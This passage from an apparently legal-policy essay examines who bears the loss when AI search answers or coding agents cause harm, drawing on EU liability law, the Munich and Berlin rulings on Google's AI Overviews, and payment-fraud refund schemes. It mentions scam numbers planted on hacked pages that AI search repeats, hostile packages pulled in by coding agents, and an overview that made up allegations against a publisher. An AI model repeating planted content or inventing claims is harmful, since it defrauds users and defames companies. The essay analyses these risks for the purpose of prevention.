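Some hobbyists will have no provider to claim against. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption may cover some of the small, more error-prone models that people run on their own computers, but it would not automatically protect a company that releases an open model as part of its business.

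The caller who pays a fake cruise line has the weakest claim. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss unless it follows from a kind of damage that the Directive covers. She would gain nothing by proving that the AI search service was defective, that it gave the number, and that nobody would otherwise have called. If the scammer also got into her computer and destroyed private files, she might recover the cost of the files, but not the payment.

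She could still use national law, which the Directive leaves in place, but in Germany that may not help much. The main provision on negligence in the German Civil Code covers harm to interests such as health and property, but not purely financial loss. Under another provision, a person who gives advice isn't liable for losses from following it unless a contract, a tort or another law makes them liable. A paying subscriber might argue that the contract required accurate answers, but a user of a free search service would find that harder to argue.

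### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The case LG München I (2026) began with searches for a publishing house's online shop in January 2026. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the shop's name. The AI Overview for that search opened with "Yes" and described dishonest business practices, subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It also included advice for victims.

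Google's system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that warned about one of those companies and didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

On 2 February the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February, 22 days after the first complaint, Google asked for more information. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

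Google argued that AI Overview was a search feature showing other people's information, so Google should be liable only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. It also cited customers' complaints about the publisher on review sites.

On 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the injunction. It banned Google from repeating eight allegations about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to ban the statement that the companies worked with a particular debt collector, because they hadn't shown this to be false. It also refused to ban another statement because it didn't appear in the overviews.

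#### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the main reasons for the ruling. The overview presented an answer in its own words and structure. It contained allegations that were in none of the linked pages. If the court had treated it like a list of search results, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because the owners of those pages had never made the allegations.

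The Munich court considered it practical for Google to compare an overview with the pages it was based on. German courts don't expect an ordinary search engine to investigate every page it links to, partly because people couldn't use the internet without search engines. The Munich court held that this reasoning doesn't extend to AI Overview, since users can still find pages through the list of links.

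The judges also rejected Google's argument that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline that readers can understand without reading the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the false statements ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory is also less sweeping than it may seem, since the court left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. It didn't have to decide this because the publisher had complained twice. Once notified, Google had to check even if the violation wasn't obvious.

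The ruling is preliminary, so the publisher only had to make its case credible, partly through a sworn statement, and did not need the fuller proof of an ordinary trial. Google announced in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). A Google spokesperson told the German site Xpert.Digital that the company invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

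### A different result in Berlin

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected a similar argument in LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume distributor objected that Google's AI answers listed cheaper imitations of its perfumes and linked to the sellers. The court held that AI Overview and AI Mode are a new format for search results, and that reasonably attentive users don't take the answers for Google's own content. It also found that Google doesn't control what the answers contain, because that depends on what other people have published.

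The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* says the Berlin and Munich decisions contradict each other and leave liability for AI search wide open. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the decisions may be compatible. Its *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) points out that the perfume answers in the Berlin case mostly stayed within the search results, whereas the Munich overview added allegations of its own. The legal tests also differed, since the Berlin court had to decide whether Google had used the trademarks in its own commercial communication.

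The compatibility argument explains the outcomes but not all of the reasoning. The Munich court emphasised that Google runs the algorithms, while the Berlin court emphasised that Google doesn't choose the content. A higher court may have to decide which matters more.

#### What carries over to fraud

The Munich ruling would help a scam victim respond if the provider argued that an AI summary is only a list of other people's statements, or blamed her for not opening the links. But she wants compensation for a past loss, and the ruling awarded no damages. The publisher wanted Google to stop, which the court could order without finding Google at fault. The ruling also protected the reputation of the company that the answer described, not the finances of someone who believed the answer.

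The Munich court relied heavily on the fact that the allegations weren't in the sources, and it had in mind a check that compared the overview with those sources. A planted phone number would usually pass that check because it appears on the page that the answer cites. A scam number copied from a hacked university page therefore looks more like the Berlin case, unless the model adds that the number is the airline's official line.

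The impersonated airline may be able to use the ruling more directly than the caller could. The Munich court banned a false claim that the publisher was connected with dubious companies. An airline could argue that an overview listing a scammer's number as the airline's also makes a false connection, and ask for an order to stop it. Such an order would protect later callers but wouldn't refund anyone who had already paid.

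### Rules on who bears the loss from payment fraud

Most of these arguments don't arise under banks' reimbursement rules, because the victim doesn't have to show where the phone number came from. Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment companies to refund most people who are tricked into making a transfer. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half.

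If a British traveller transfers £600 to a fake cruise line, her bank may deduct up to £100 from her refund, so she gets at least £500. If it deducts the full £100, her bank and the bank that received the money each bear £250. Her bank can refuse the refund if she took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but an ordinary failure to spot a scam isn't enough. It can't apply the deduction or the gross-negligence exception to customers whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves.

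The scheme covers transfers between UK accounts, but not card payments, gift cards or transfers abroad. Alex Rivlin, who paid by card, would have had to use his card company's dispute process even if he had lived in London. AI providers don't contribute to the refunds, and neither do the search engines or social networks where many scams begin.

The EU has chosen a narrower duty to refund. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but its rules don't apply yet. Under the agreement, a bank must refund a customer who pays a fraudster posing as the bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. This would help someone who got a false number for their bank from an AI answer, but not someone who got a false number for an airline.

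The agreement also lets payment companies recover money from online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. AI search may not qualify, because EU law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public at their request. A forum that hosts a scammer's post fits this definition, but AI search that writes a summary for one person doesn't fit it well. It would fit even less well if other courts followed the Munich ruling and treated the summary as the provider's own statement.

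Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires companies in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Companies that fail to do so face large fines. The framework doesn't guarantee victims a refund, but they can seek compensation if they show that a company's breach contributed to their loss, even if that company isn't the AI provider.

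The Australian government chose banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms as the first sectors. For search engines, the plan covered paid advertising, so an unpaid AI summary would fall outside it, although the law lets the government add other services later. The duties depend on further rules for each sector, so they didn't all begin when parliament passed the law.

| Rules | When the victim gets money back | A fake airline number from AI search | Does the AI provider pay? |
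|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement scheme | After being tricked into a UK bank transfer | Covered if the victim pays by UK transfer | No |
| EU Payment Services Regulation, as agreed | After paying someone posing as their bank | Refund duty doesn't apply | Unlikely, unless AI search counts as a platform |
| Australian framework | If a regulated company's breach contributed | Possible claim against a bank or telephone company | Not under the first planned sectors |

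### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm. The party who can avoid the harm most cheaply differs between scam calls and hostile packages, and the current rules often put the cost on someone else.

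It is inefficient for users to check phone numbers, because they would have to check all of them to catch the few that are false. In the invented airline example at the start, a million people asked for the number in a month and one false number caused an average loss of $9,000. If each person spent a minute checking, with their time valued at $10 an hour, the checks would cost about $167,000. They would also catch other false numbers, but they would have to prevent about 19 times the $9,000 loss to justify the time.

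People are better placed to notice that something is wrong later in the call. Only the caller hears the supposed airline ask for gift cards or remote access to a computer, and they lose nothing by refusing. This supports rules that refund people who trusted an ordinary-looking answer but allow a claim to be refused if the person was extremely careless.

The AI provider can check a number once for everyone who asks. Suppose it pays someone $50 for an hour's work each month to verify the contact details of each of the 374 brands in the Israeli study. That would cost $18,700 a month, which would be covered by preventing the losses from three false numbers like the one in the example. This estimate leaves out the engineering work, the genuine numbers that such a check might block, and the millions of small businesses that nobody could verify by hand. But for large brands that scammers are known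 to target, the provider can probably prevent the call more cheaply than anyone else.

Banks act later, but they can stop a scam whether the number came from an AI answer, a list of links or a text message. American Express blocked the charge to Marcia Hannon without knowing how she had found the number. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the account that will receive the money. A customer who thinks she is paying an airline may stop when she learns that the account belongs to a private person. However, every extra check delays some legitimate payments, and customers can learn to ignore warnings.

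It makes sense for banks to refund victims, but if only banks pay, AI providers have little financial reason to remove false numbers. If a provider spends $18,700 on checks and prevents $100,000 in fraud, the banks keep most of the savings. Letting banks recover part of a refund from the provider would change this. That right could begin once somebody had reported the number, as with platforms in the EU agreement, so that providers wouldn't have to pay for planted pages they couldn't have known about.

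Such a rule would depend on providers accepting reports, because a provider could otherwise avoid liability by making itself hard to notify. Google had no working email address for the publisher's complaint, and it classed the Israeli researchers' planted numbers as out of scope for its security programme. The impersonated companies could easily help, because an airline can immediately recognise a number that isn't its own.

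No bank can reverse the harm from a hostile package, and a programmer often can't tell one from an obscure but genuine package. The developer of the coding agent seems best placed to act, for example by making the agent search for the right project before it downloads anything. Registries can also block some recurring names for everyone. The Directive gives developers of commercial agents a reason to add such checks, but a weaker one than the total harm would justify, because companies can't claim under it for their own losses.
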